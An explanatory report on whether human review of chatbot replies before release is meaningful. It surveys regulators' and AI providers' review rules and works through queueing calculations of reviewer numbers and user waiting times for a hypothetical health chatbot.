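# Whether human review before release is meaningful for real-time conversational AI

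## What review before release means, and what changes when the AI answers in seconds

Review before release means that a person reads what an AI system has written, and can change or stop it, before the user sees it. Some laws and company policies require this when the text could affect someone's health, money or legal position. The practice comes from offices where one person drafts a document, such as a solicitor's letter, a hospital report or a newspaper story, and another approves it.

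Review before release is poorly suited to real-time conversational AI, meaning chatbots and voice assistants that answer each message within seconds. A busy service answers many thousands of messages an hour, and people use it because it is quick, but a human reviewer is slower. A rule that requires review may therefore lead to useful checking or to rubber-stamping, in which reviewers approve answers without examining them closely enough to find their faults. The result depends a good deal on what reviewers see, when they see it, and what they have the power to do about it.

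### How a reply comes about

Suppose someone asks a health advice chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The software sends the question and the earlier conversation to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. Most products display the words as they arrive, so the user starts reading the answer before the model has finished generating it.

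Each reply in a conversation can affect the ones that follow. If an answer mentions kidney trouble, the user may ask about the symptoms, and the next answer will build on both that question and the earlier answer. Review rules apply to a single reply, meaning one message from the system to the user, but a mistake in the third reply can carry over into the fourth and fifth, and a delay to the third holds up everything after it. Reviewing every reply in a ten-reply conversation means ten delays, compared with one for a letter.

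If this imaginary chatbot sends 10,000 replies an hour, or nearly three a second, and 1 in 100 is faulty, it sends 100 faulty replies an hour. Faulty here means that a competent clinician who read the reply carefully would have changed or stopped it. These numbers are invented, but such faults have occurred. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions), describes Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot that a British National Health Service practice offered to patients. In some instances it failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

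### Four points at which a person can check

The operator of the health chatbot can put a person in any of four places.

- Before release, in pre-publication review. The operator holds the whole reply back and shows the user nothing until the reviewer has acted.
- During the conversation, in live supervision. A person watches the exchange as it happens and can stop it, without approving each reply.
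- Afterwards, on every reply, in post-release review. The user has already read the text, and the reviewer can correct or withdraw it.
- Afterwards, on a chosen fraction of replies, in sampled review. The aim is to estimate how the system performs.

Of these, only pre-publication review could keep all 100 faulty replies from users, and only if the reviewers were perfect. A live supervisor reads a faulty reply at about the same time as the user and can at best step in before the next one. How much a post-release correction helps depends on what the user has done in the meantime. If the chatbot states the wrong dose and the correction arrives ten minutes later, the user may already have taken the tablets.

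With sampled review, most users get no individual protection. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, reviewers would see about 10 of the hour's 100 faulty replies and miss the other 90. The EDPS acknowledges that sampling is sometimes the only practical option when volumes are high, but warns that harm may already have happened before anyone checks, and that errors may affect groups the sample misses.

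According to the EDPS, oversight can matter most just before an output takes effect, because an operator can still intervene. That period might last days for a loan application, but it is close to zero for a reply that appears on screen as the model generates it, unless the operator deliberately makes the user wait.

Testing a chatbot before launch is valuable, but it differs from reviewing its replies before release, since nobody testing in March can read a reply that the model will generate in June. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, likewise states in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement in what the system later decides.

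### Why "publication" is an awkward word

A newspaper article is fully written before an editor reads it, and one edit serves every reader. If an editor spends an hour on a story that 100,000 people read, that is about 0.04 seconds of editing per reader. A chatbot reply goes privately to one reader, so a minute of review protects one person for one turn of the conversation.

The size of the audience can't be the whole difference, because a drafted letter also has a single reader. But the letter is finished when the reviewer picks it up, and the sender can usually post it tomorrow, whereas a conversation isn't finished until the user stops writing. This affects accuracy as well as speed, because replies that are each acceptable can add up to bad advice. For example, the health chatbot might correctly give the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and, two replies later, correctly describe a cold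 remedy as suitable for adults. If the remedy contains paracetamol, the user may take too much. A reviewer who reads each reply without the rest of the conversation could reasonably approve both.

An approval also does not carry over to the next user. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and no two conversations have quite the same history, so tomorrow's answer to the same question will probably be worded differently and may differ in content. An operator could avoid this by having clinicians approve a fixed set of answers and limiting the software to choosing among them. Review would then work much as it does at a newspaper, but the chatbot could not respond to anything outside that set.

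"Release" or "delivery" describes the moment better than "publication." Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, places the review of medical and other high-risk recommendations before someone receives them as advice, with no mention of publication. For a chatbot, release is the moment the text reaches the user.

### What makes a review meaningful

European data protection lawyers have argued for years about when a human check is real, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so it may be tempted to involve one in name only. European regulators wrote in joint guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot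 escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

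Regulators enforce this. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million over the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber plans to appeal. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies do include human reviews, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as a human review.

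Most chatbot replies, such as an explanation of how ibuprofen interacts with another drug, are not decisions of this kind because they don't determine anyone's rights. A chatbot that refused a patient an appointment might well fall under such rules, since the ICO lists access to medical interventions among the things that make a decision significant. But for ordinary health advice, the Article 22 guidance is useful mainly as the most detailed account available of how real human involvement differs from token involvement.

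The ICO's version, which concerns the UK GDPR, requires a human to act before the organisation applies each decision, while a change is still possible. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they would leave some decisions unchecked. By that standard, neither post-release review nor sampled review would qualify, however well the operator ran them. The text is still a draft. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

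The EDPS, which makes clear that it is not interpreting the law, instead defines oversight as meaningful when the human's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and training in a job description, but it can only establish an improvement by measuring it. Both kinds of test seem necessary. Review of a chatbot's replies is therefore meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to judge them, and if the review measurably changes what the operator releases.

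A reviewer needs more information than the reply itself. The Dutch Data Protection Authority asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In its example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the supervisor can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A chatbot's reviewer rarely has such an advantage. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the whole conversation, because the user may have mentioned kidney disease four messages before asking about ibuprofen. Even then, the reviewer has only the information the model had, unless someone asks the user a further question, which takes another exchange.

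A competent reviewer has to know both the subject and how language models go wrong. For health advice, that means knowing about drug interactions and knowing that models often make mistakes in fluent, confident prose. A reviewer who knows only the subject may be looking for the mistakes that a tired colleague would make.

The EDPS recommends that human overseers have a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight. Time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or stop checking it, when it is wrong.

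A reviewer's authority to override a system can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff had the formal power to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. A chatbot reviewer could be in much the same position if their employer tracks average waiting time, because every reply they stop lengthens the wait.

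The last condition, a measurable effect, is easy to misread. Operators tend to have a record of how often reviewers agreed with the system, but that rate alone is weak evidence of an effect. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about independent judgment. With the health chatbot, a perfect reviewer would approve 9,900 of the hour's 10,000 replies and stop the other 100, for an agreement rate of 99%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would score 100%, only one percentage point higher. A reviewer who altered 100 sound replies and passed all 100 faulty ones would score 99%, the same as the perfect reviewer.

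What the operator needs is the catch rate, the share of faulty replies that the reviewer detects. One way to get it is to plant faults. The EDPS suggests regularly inserting simulated anomalies into the work and recording how accurately and quickly the operators respond. For a chatbot that would mean slipping known bad replies into the review queue, with a safeguard so that none reaches a user, and counting how many the reviewers stop. The arithmetic is then short. If the fault rate (the share of all replies that are faulty) is *f* and the catch rate is *c*, the share of replies that go out faulty is

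*f* × (1 − *c*),

provided that reviewers correct what they catch and add no mistakes of their own. With a fault rate of 1 in 100 and a catch rate of 60%, the health chatbot still sends 40 faulty replies an hour, down from 100.

Halving the model's fault rate removes as many faulty replies as a reviewer who catches half of them, and it doesn't delay the replies. The EDPS takes roughly the same position. It holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem and should not be used until its developers fix it. The EDPS sets no threshold for "frequent", and people could disagree about whether 1 in 100 is too many, though it probably is for advice about medicines.

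Some researchers would add the reviewer's intentions to the list. The EDPS adopts this idea from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues and illustrates it with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop them, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Intentions are hard to observe, but a reviewer who doesn't care about faults will presumably catch few of them, so measuring the catch rate should reveal most of the problem.

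Responsibility for a reply is separate from finding its faults. An organisation can name a clinician who answers for everything the chatbot sends, which may be worth doing for patients who want redress, but this doesn't change *f* or *c*. Anthropic's policy separately requires that a qualified person review the recommendation and that this person remain responsible for its accuracy. The EDPS warns against using the human to deflect accountability for the system. When an operator misses an alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage before they ask why the operator failed to act.

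## What the rules require

Some rules set by companies and legislatures forbid operators to send AI-generated text without human review, while others require a warning label only if no one has reviewed the text. Several of the rules that cover chatbots require the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but don't require review.

### Anthropic's review clause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most direct requirement for review before release. Its current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the document. The policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before an individual who might rely on it receives it as advice. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience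 to evaluate the output, and who holds a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity.

The duty applies in eleven areas, including legal advice, lending, hiring and immigration status. The medical area, which includes mental health, covers diagnosis, changes to a treatment or dose, and interpreting someone's symptoms for triage (judging how urgently a person needs care).

Anthropic therefore names only two of the conditions for meaningful review, competence and authority. It does not set a minimum review time, list what the reviewer must be able to see, or ask for evidence that the review catches anything. Any such requirements would have to be inferred from the word "meaningfully", which Anthropic does not define.

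Anthropic exempts general information from review as long as the chatbot doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances, so a chatbot may explain how beta blockers work without a reviewer. Anthropic also exempts wellness content on subjects such as sleep and stress, internal drafts, and help in understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, provided the help doesn't turn into a further recommendation.

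Where the law permits, a few decisions wholly in the individual's favour also need no reviewer: paying an insurance claim in full, approving care that a clinician has ordered, and granting a health service or a public benefit. The waiver makes sense for claims because a mistaken approval costs the insurer, not the patient. It does not cover reassuring advice, such as telling someone that a lump is nothing to worry about, which is welcome news but may be among the most dangerous replies a health chatbot can send.

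When Claude controls machinery such as a vehicle or a press, Anthropic accepts live supervision in place of human approval for each command. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed or force. Anthropic seems to accept that nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm, yet for high-risk advice from a chatbot it still requires the kind of review that suits letters, in which someone checks the text before it is sent.

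The clause used to be broader and cruder. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review "any content" before consumers received it. Read literally, that includes a chatbot's greeting. Anthropic had automated conversation in mind, since the same policy told businesses with chatbots to disclose that users were talking to an AI system, but it did not explain how a professional could review every message from a medical chatbot. The policy also banned outright automated decisions about individuals' loans, jobs and housing.

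By June 2024 Anthropic had narrowed the duty to advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals. For other content it described review as "strongly encouraged but not mandatory". It had also replaced its ban on automated loan, job and housing decisions with human review. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the requirements covered consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. The earlier clause that ConductAtlas quotes called only for review "prior to dissemination or finalization"; the words "meaningfully" and "authority" were added later. Over three years, Anthropic has exempted more and more replies from review and asked more of the people who review the rest.

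Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn, restrict or cut off customers who break the policy. But it can presumably observe only the traffic through its own systems. Unlike the operator, it mostly doesn't know whether a nurse read the reply before the patient did.

### OpenAI's looser wording

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* contains the plainest instruction to check every output. It tells people who post or livestream output from the company's models to "Manually review each generation before sharing or while streaming." The reviewer is whoever typed the prompt and needs no expertise. "While streaming" also allows them to review the text at the same moment the audience sees it. The wording dates from the days of GPT-3, an early language model, and covers people who show others their own results, not companies whose chatbots answer the public.

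OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to have a human review outputs before use "wherever possible", especially in high-stakes domains and for computer code. It adds that reviewers need the information required to verify the output, so someone checking a summary of notes should be able to open the original notes. The advice is more specific on this point than Anthropic's binding clause. But a developer whose product answers in two seconds can decide that review isn't possible and still be following the advice.

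The binding rule on advice is in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. Nobody may build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Involvement is much looser than review. A doctor who wrote a chatbot's instructions is involved, and so is one who reads fifty transcripts a week. OpenAI does not specify whether either kind of involvement would be appropriate.

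A neighbouring rule forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in medicine, credit, housing and other sensitive areas "without human review". OpenAI counts decisions, transactions and submissions as actions, along with "other steps" that materially affect someone's rights or safety. Rejecting an insurance claim clearly counts. A sentence of advice that the user can ignore probably doesn't, although "other steps" is vague enough to argue over.

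OpenAI's previous *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited the "provision" of licensed advice without a professional, which some readers might have taken to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Baker Donelson, a law firm, explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for medical and legal advice as before. OpenAI aimed the 2026 rule at those who build or offer tools for others, which brought the text closer to that practice.

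OpenAI used to approve applications, rather than individual replies, before developers released them. According to the changelog of its usage policies, developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications on 9 November 2022. After that, it relied on automated and manual monitoring for violations.

### California: review in place of a warning

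The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each such message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the top of an email and throughout a chat, and an audio system must speak it at the start and end. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) notes that the law does not cover messages about scheduling and billing.

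Subdivision (b) of California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75 exempts a communication from the requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The legislature set no standard for how closely the provider must read.

This gives practices a real incentive to have clinicians review letters, which they may well read anyway, but almost none to have them review chatbot replies. Displaying a banner takes almost no effort, while spending a minute on every reply would take up a lot of clinicians' time. A practice with a busy chatbot will therefore show the banner, so in effect AB 3030 regulates chatbots by requiring disclosure.

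Waiving disclosure for reviewed messages also has a drawback. If a clinician approves a message without reading it, the patient gets neither a real check nor a warning that AI wrote it. Anthropic avoids this by requiring both review and disclosure.

AB 3030 remains in force; the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists its requirements as existing law. That analysis is of a newer bill, AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Most California laws of this kind take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), which reproduces the signed text. Once AB 1979 takes effect, health facilities and practices may not let AI "independently perform" clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. AI may still help patients find information at their request if this involves no professional judgment.

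An earlier version of AB 1979 came closer to a review duty. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, it required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" clinical decisions based on AI output. The July amendments replaced this with a duty on employers to take reasonable steps so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment. A practice can preserve clinicians' ability to intervene without asking them to read any particular reply.

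### Illinois: no AI in the therapeutic conversation

Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for mental health. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

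The Illinois act allows AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans if the licensed professional reviews and approves them. A treatment plan can wait until the therapist has time to review it. The act does not make the same allowance for AI's therapeutic conversations with clients.

The act permits therapists to use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and defines both to exclude therapeutic communication. On that reading, a therapist could not lawfully send a client an AI-written reply, even after reviewing it in full. However, the clause on reviewed recommendations supports the opposite conclusion, and if the therapist reads every reply before sending it, the AI is arguably not interacting "directly" with the client.

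Religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy are exempt. Replies outside a "clinical or professional setting" are also exempt, because the definition of therapeutic communication requires such a setting. The separate ban on offering therapy to the public may still cover them, however. The definition of licensed professional does not include physicians, so the specific limits on therapists' use of AI do not appear to apply to psychiatrists.

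A related California bill, SB 903, would have banned psychotherapy through AI unless it met the bill's conditions, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate agreed to the final text 40 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most high-risk systems, the article does not require anyone to approve each output, and live supervision could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against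 a watch list, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules. According to National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit. Systems that form part of regulated products, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

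Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. As in California, review removes this obligation. The text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

The EU is far stricter than California about what counts as human review. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define it as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, and "cursory editorial approval" do not qualify. If AI substantially changes the text after the sign-off, the exception no longer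 applies. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they describe review more fully than any of the other texts.

That description rarely applies to a chatbot's replies. The European Commission treats a text as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Its example of text outside the rule is a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. The rule does not cover an ordinary private conversation, but it might cover a health agency's bot that answered questions in a public comment thread.

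Chatbots fall instead under Article 50's first paragraph. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must design conversational systems so that users learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### One question about a racing heart

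Suppose a user tells a chatbot that for two weeks their heart has raced at night, their chest has felt tight, and worries about work have kept them awake. They ask what to do. The chatbot replies that anxiety is the likely cause, suggests a breathing exercise, and recommends seeing a doctor if the symptoms last another month. A careful clinician would probably change this reply, because chest tightness should be examined sooner and the user should know which signs call for an ambulance.

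If a start-up runs the chatbot on Claude, a qualified person must review the reply before the user sees it, because it interprets one person's symptoms and offers a diagnosis. The user next asks how long to hold each breath. The answer is probably wellness content, which the start-up can send at once. Then the user asks whether to stop taking a decongestant, and that answer requires review again. The start-up therefore has to classify every reply before release to know whether it needs a reviewer.

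An operator could avoid needing a reviewer by having the model answer personal questions with general information, such as a list of common causes of a racing heart. The user would then have to work out alone which cause applied. Anthropic's exclusion for general information gives operators a reason to make answers less specific, which may or may not make those answers safer.

If the same chatbot used an OpenAI model, the start-up would need appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, assuming a diagnosis counts as advice that requires a licence. It is not clear that anyone would have to read this reply.

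Many people skip the start-up and ask Claude or ChatGPT directly. Both usage policies bind the companies' users, and neither company promises in them that a clinician will read its own assistant's answers. Taken literally, Anthropic's text might require the person with the tight chest, as the user, to find a qualified reviewer before relying on the reply, though Anthropic can hardly have intended that. Apparently, Claude can give the same advice without review in Anthropic's own app but only after review in a customer's app, although the risk to the user's heart is the same in both.

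Under AB 3030, a Californian medical practice could send the reply without a clinician reading it if the practice displayed the disclaimer and told the user how to reach a human. The law would not apply to a start-up that is not a clinic or a medical practice. Once AB 1979 takes effect, the practice's position will be less clear, because diagnosis is ordinarily a licensed function and a chatbot that diagnoses alone appears to perform it independently. Having a clinician approve the reply before release would be safest, though AB 1979 does not require it.

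In Illinois, a chatbot run by a counselling practice may not offer reassurance in response to psychological distress, such as anxiety, because that is therapeutic communication. The state's act does not cover advice to have a doctor examine the chest, which concerns physical health. A reply that contains both can therefore be partly unlawful.

A chatbot run by an EU operator must make clear that it is an AI system, but nobody has to review its replies before they are sent. If the software counts as a medical device or as a system for emergency patient triage, Article 14 of the EU AI Act may later require people to be able to oversee it, but not to approve each message.

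### Where the gap lies

As of December 2026, none of these laws requires a person to read every reply from a general health chatbot before the user does. The closest requirement is a supplier's condition of use, which an operator can avoid by choosing another supplier's model. The laws use human review for text that can wait, such as treatment plans and published articles, and disclosure or a ban for live conversations. Disclosure may make the user with the racing heart more cautious, but it doesn't correct the bad advice.

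| Text | What triggers it | Who reviews, and when | Main exemptions | Role of review | The racing-heart reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy, November 2026 | Individual recommendations in 11 high-risk areas | Qualified person, before delivery | General information, wellness, explaining an existing diagnosis, some wholly favourable decisions | Demanded for each recommendation | Needs review in a customer's product |
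| OpenAI, sharing policy | Posting or livestreaming one's own results | The person sharing, before or during | Not aimed at chatbots serving others | Demanded for each output shared | No effect |
| OpenAI, developer advice | Any use of outputs | A human, before use | Cases where review is not possible | Recommended | Review advisable |
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Tools giving others licensed advice; high-stakes actions | Licensed professional for advice, no timing given; human review for actions | Advice that needs no licence | Demanded for actions; "involvement" for advice | Professional involved, reply possibly unread |
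| California AB 3030 | Care providers' AI messages on clinical information | Licensed or certified provider, if the sender wants the waiver | Scheduling and billing | Rewarded: no disclaimer | Disclaimer or review, for care providers only |
| California AB 1979, normally from January 2027 | Care providers' use of AI in clinical work | Licensed provider keeps the ability to judge, no timing given | Communication without professional judgment | Not expressly demanded | AI may not diagnose independently |
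| Illinois therapy act | AI in therapy | Licensed professional, for recommendations and treatment plans | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | Demanded for plans; live AI therapy banned | Reassurance banned in a counselling practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | Human overseers, during use | Systems outside the high-risk class | Approval of each output only for biometric identification | Oversight if the system is high-risk |
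| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that converse with people | Nobody | Cases where the AI is obvious | None: disclosure | User must know it is AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published text on matters of public interest | Knowledgeable reviewer or editor, before publication | Private chatbot replies | Rewarded: no label | No effect |

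## How many reviewers and how long a wait

An operator that follows Anthropic's clause to the letter needs enough qualified people to review the model's output before users see it. How many reviewers it needs and how long users wait are questions for queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Telephone companies faced the same problem when deciding how many lines and switchboard operators to provide.

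### Replies in a queue

Take three quantities: the arrival rate λ, which is how many replies the model produces per hour; the reading time *t*, which is how long a reviewer spends on one reply on average; and the number of reviewers on duty, *N*. The arrival rate times the reading time gives the load,

*R* = λ × *t*,

which is the average number of reviewers who are reading at any moment, provided that there are enough of them to keep up.

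The health chatbot from the first section sends 10,000 replies an hour. If a reviewer needs 60 seconds for each, each hour's replies take 10,000 minutes to review, so about 167 people must read without pause. Sixty seconds is roughly enough to read 250 words once, and leaves no time to look up a dose.

With fewer than 167 reviewers, the backlog grows for as long as the traffic keeps up. Having exactly 167 doesn't work well either, because replies arrive irregularly. None may arrive in one second and six in the next, and a reviewer can't store an idle moment for later use. In 1917 the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published formulas that show how much this irregularity matters. The one for queues, now called Erlang C, gives the chance *P* that a new arrival has to wait because everyone is busy. For *N* greater than *R*,

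*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*),

where *X* = (*R*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *R*)

and *S* = 1 + *R* + *R*²/2! + … + *R*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

The average wait before anyone starts reading, counting the replies that don't wait at all, is then

*P* × *t* / (*N* − *R*).

In the last expression, the wait depends on the gap between the number of reviewers and the load. When that gap is small, adding a few reviewers shortens the wait greatly.

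| Reviewers on duty | Share of time each spends reading | Chance that a reply waits | Average wait before reading | Average delay including reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 99.8% | 97% | about 2 min 54 s | about 3 min 54 s |
| 170 | 98% | 72% | 13 s | 73 s |
| 185 | 90% | 11% | 0.4 s | just over 60 s |

With 185 reviewers there is almost no queue, but the user still waits while someone reads each reply. Even if a reviewer is free the instant the model finishes, review adds a minute to each turn and ten minutes to a conversation of ten replies. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten that delay.

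Call centres have an easier problem because a caller's wait ends when an agent answers. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008), which uses records from an American bank's call centre, describes a once-common target that 80% of callers should wait less than 20 seconds. The health chatbot would need only 171 reviewers to start reviewing 80% of replies within that time, but its users would still have to wait for the review itself, which takes longer.

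The same paper gives a rule of thumb for spare staff, which is to add a multiple of √*R* to the load, *R*. The square root of 167 is about 13, so 185 reviewers is the load plus about 1.4 times its square root. A service ten times as busy would need about 58 spare reviewers, not 180, for a similar chance of waiting. Large services therefore need relatively few spare reviewers to handle irregular arrivals, and their difficulty is the load itself, which grows in proportion to traffic.

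The 185 reviewers are those on duty at any one time. Keeping that many on duty day and night takes about 777 employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. Each reviewer would read for 54 minutes of every hour on duty, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPS's advice to cap an overseer's workload.

### Why the real wait would be longer

Erlang's formula assumes that traffic is steady on average, but real traffic has busy hours. A team of 185 reviewers can read at most 11,100 replies an hour. If 12,000 arrive between eight and nine in the evening, 900 are still waiting at nine, and a reply that arrives at nine waits about five minutes. With 170 reviewers, a rise in traffic of just over 2% would start a backlog.

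The formula also assumes a particular spread of reading times, with many short ones and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts and show what happens when the spread is wider. They treat the team as a single server, for which the average wait is the product of three factors:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*²)/2 × the average reading time,

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use and *v* is the standard deviation of the reading times divided by their average. The first factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The middle factor equals 1 under Erlang's assumption. Suppose instead that one reply in 20 takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to check a rare drug combination, and the others take about half a minute. The average is still a minute, but the middle factor rises to about 2.6. For a large team working close to capacity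 the effect is similar, so the 13-second wait with 170 reviewers would become something like 34 seconds.

Faults that reviewers miss also create work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, some return to the same team as complaints and corrections. At a catch rate of 60%, the health chatbot still sends 40 faulty replies an hour. If half of these led to a complaint that took a clinician ten minutes, the complaints would occupy 3.3 people, the entire margin between a load of 167 and a staff of 170, so the queue would never settle.

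Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when the queue is long, the efficient response is for reviewers to check less. A minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so a team trying to keep total delay down will let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the others. This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, but it shows how reviewers could end up rubber-stamping drafts without being lazy or acting in bad faith.

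Alternatively, the operator can protect the time spent reading each reply by limiting how many enter the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) analyses such a cap for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences. If review capacity is fixed and demand keeps growing, either the backlog grows without limit or the share of output that people review must fall towards zero. The health chatbot's 185 reviewers can read every reply at 10,000 an hour, but at most 55% at 20,000 and 28% at 40,000. The rest would have to be sent unread or withheld.

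The formulas are too pessimistic in one respect, because they leave out users who give up. A chatbot user who has waited five minutes may well close the window. Such departures keep the queue from growing forever, but the operator has still failed to serve those users.

### Reading the earlier turns

A minute per reply also assumes that the reviewer already knows what the conversation is about. In the first section's paracetamol example, only someone who had read both replies would notice the risk of an overdose. If replies go to whichever reviewer is free, each new reviewer has to read the earlier messages first.

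Suppose catching up takes 20 seconds for each earlier exchange. The first reply in a conversation then takes 60 seconds to review, the second 80, and the tenth 240. Over a conversation of *n* replies, the average is

60 + 20 × (*n* − 1)/2 seconds,

or 150 seconds when *n* is 10. The load rises from 167 reviewers to 417. If conversations ran to 30 replies, the average would be nearly six minutes, and the user would wait more than ten for the last reply, even with no queue at all.

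Giving each conversation its own reviewer, who remembers the earlier turns, would be cheaper. Say users take 30 seconds to read a reply and type the next message. With a minute of review, each turn takes about 90 seconds, ignoring the few seconds the model needs, so a ten-reply conversation lasts 15 minutes. Ten thousand replies an hour amounts to a thousand such conversations an hour, with 250 open at any time. The operator needs 250 reviewers plus some spares, well below 417, even though each is idle a third of the time, while the user reads and types.

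If a reviewer fills the idle time with a second conversation, both users will sometimes wait for the reviewer at the same time, and the reviewer must avoid confusing the two patients' medicines.

### The same sum for ChatGPT

The newest official count of ChatGPT's traffic appears to be from July 2025. TechRound reports that OpenAI confirmed more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts that at roughly 29,000 a second. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* still quoted the July 2025 number in 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page of usage statistics updated in October 2026, gives shares and rankings but no total.

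If each prompt gets one reply, each reply takes 60 seconds to read, reviewers don't reread earlier turns, and traffic is spread evenly over the day, about 1.74 million people must be reading at every moment. Keeping that many people reading would take 7.3 million employees working 40-hour weeks. Spare staff would add fewer than 2,000 to the 1.74 million (1.4 times its square root), which hardly changes the total. Cutting the reading time to five seconds would still leave about 145,000 people reading at once, and five seconds is barely enough to see what a reply is about.

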